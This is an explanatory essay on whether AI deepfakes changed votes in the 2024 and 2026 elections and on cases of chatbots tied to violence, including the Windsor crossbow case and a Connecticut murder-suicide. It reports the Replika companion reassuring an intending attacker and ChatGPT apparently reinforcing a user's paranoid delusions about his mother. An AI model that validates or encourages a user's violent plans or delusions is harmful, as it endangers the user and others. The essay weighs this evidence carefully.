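There is reason to doubt that AI fakes changed many votes in the 2024 elections, which many people had expected them to disrupt. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, examined cases from around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They also judged that people could have made similar deceptive content without AI at modest cost. According to *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence*, the researcher Sam Stockwell concluded that most exposure to such content reinforced what voters already believed. His conclusion is less reassuring about violence, because a person who is already hostile doesn't need to be converted.

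Political advertisers greatly increased their use of AI in the American midterm elections of 2026. By early October, Franz and Ridout (2026) had found that many of the ads did not disclose their use of AI, as they reported in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. Ten days later, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted more than 220 AI-generated political ads, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026).

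Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that this spending was more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the advertisements. The increase is so steep because campaigns had spent almost nothing on promoting such advertisements before. These figures imply a total of at most about $62,000 in 2024.

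The amount campaigns spent on AI ads doesn't show whether the ads worked. Less than two weeks before the vote, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) described their effect on the election as still unknown. After the vote, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported heavy Republican losses. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Senate race in Texas.

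The election results make it unlikely that the advertisements gave Republicans a decisive advantage everywhere, but they don't show that voters ignored them. The advertisements could have reduced Talarico's winning margin by one percentage point without changing the result. A Republican victory would have been equally weak evidence that the advertisements worked, because the economy or the president's popularity could have explained it. Measuring the advertisements' effect would take a randomised or natural experiment.

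### The man with the crossbow

The evidence on violence consists of a few individual cases. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, who was carrying a loaded crossbow in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He said he was there to kill the Queen. Earlier that month he had joined Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and made one called Sarai. He and the chatbot exchanged more than 5,000 messages, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*.

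The court heard psychiatric evidence over six days, so the chatbot's role is unusually well documented. In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023), the judge concluded that Chail had the idea of killing the Queen earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic. Chail said he wanted revenge for the 1919 massacre at Amritsar in India. He may have rewritten parts of his journal to fit this story, but other records confirm that he was planning before he first talked to the chatbot, Sarai. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December.

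The chatbot seems to have encouraged him, though it did not give him the aim. Three days before his arrest, he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. A psychiatrist who treated him thought his loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to such encouragement. The prosecution's psychiatrist thought the chatbot's supportive programming might have strengthened his intentions. Chail also said he had expected to be united with Sarai after death, which was quite a big motive for him.

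But the chatbot had also told him that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds and decided to give himself up, and Hilliard accepted that he had abandoned the plan for this reason. Since childhood Chail had seen or imagined several figures, whom he sometimes called angels, and he said they had also encouraged him by telling him he was on the right path. He might therefore have gone to Windsor without the app, and might then not have given himself up.

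### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Police and companies have since confirmed that other attackers used chatbots. In January 2025 a soldier blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, and the city's police said he had used ChatGPT while planning. That May a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Federal investigators said he had sought technical information from an AI chat program.

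Investigators said that both men used AI to get information, and did not describe it as the source of their motives. The cases are therefore relevant to the fear that AI will help people who are already hostile. Whether AI made a difference depends on what the men could have found without it. OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave the Las Vegas attacker only information that was already public.

In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI said it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent misuse, but had not alerted the police because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. The ban doesn't show whether the conversations created the attacker's intention, strengthened it or only recorded it.

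A case in Connecticut more directly raises the possibility that a chatbot could turn someone against another person. In August 2025 a man killed his mother and himself after posting videos of conversations in which ChatGPT appeared to support his paranoid beliefs. His mother's estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that the chatbot had reinforced his delusions and directed them at her. The man already had a history of mental illness, so it would be hard to establish how much ChatGPT contributed.

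### Why the cases don't give a rate

More than a billion people use AI, so some attackers will be users by chance. About half of American adults use chatbots. If American attackers used them at the same rate, about half of attackers would be users even if chatbots had no effect on violence.

To estimate the effect of chatbots on attacks, researchers would need to compare attackers with similar people who had not attacked anyone, and to know what both groups had discussed with chatbots. Suppose 60 of 100 attackers had used a chatbot. Attackers are often young men, and if 65% of young men use chatbots, 60 is slightly fewer than expected. Like the investigations of Facebook in Myanmar, the known cases start from an attack and have no comparison group.

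Other cases probably remain hidden. An attacker may delete the conversations or use a model that leaves no record with any company, and investigators may not look for such conversations. The European Union's code of practice requires companies to report deaths in which their models were involved, but only when they know or have good reason to suspect that involvement. Publicly known cases may also be unrepresentative, because journalists are more likely to report a conversation in which a chatbot encouraged a killer than one about homework.

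Records of attacks also leave out people whom a chatbot talked out of violence. If Chail had remembered Sarai's words at home instead of in the castle grounds, no court would have examined their conversations.
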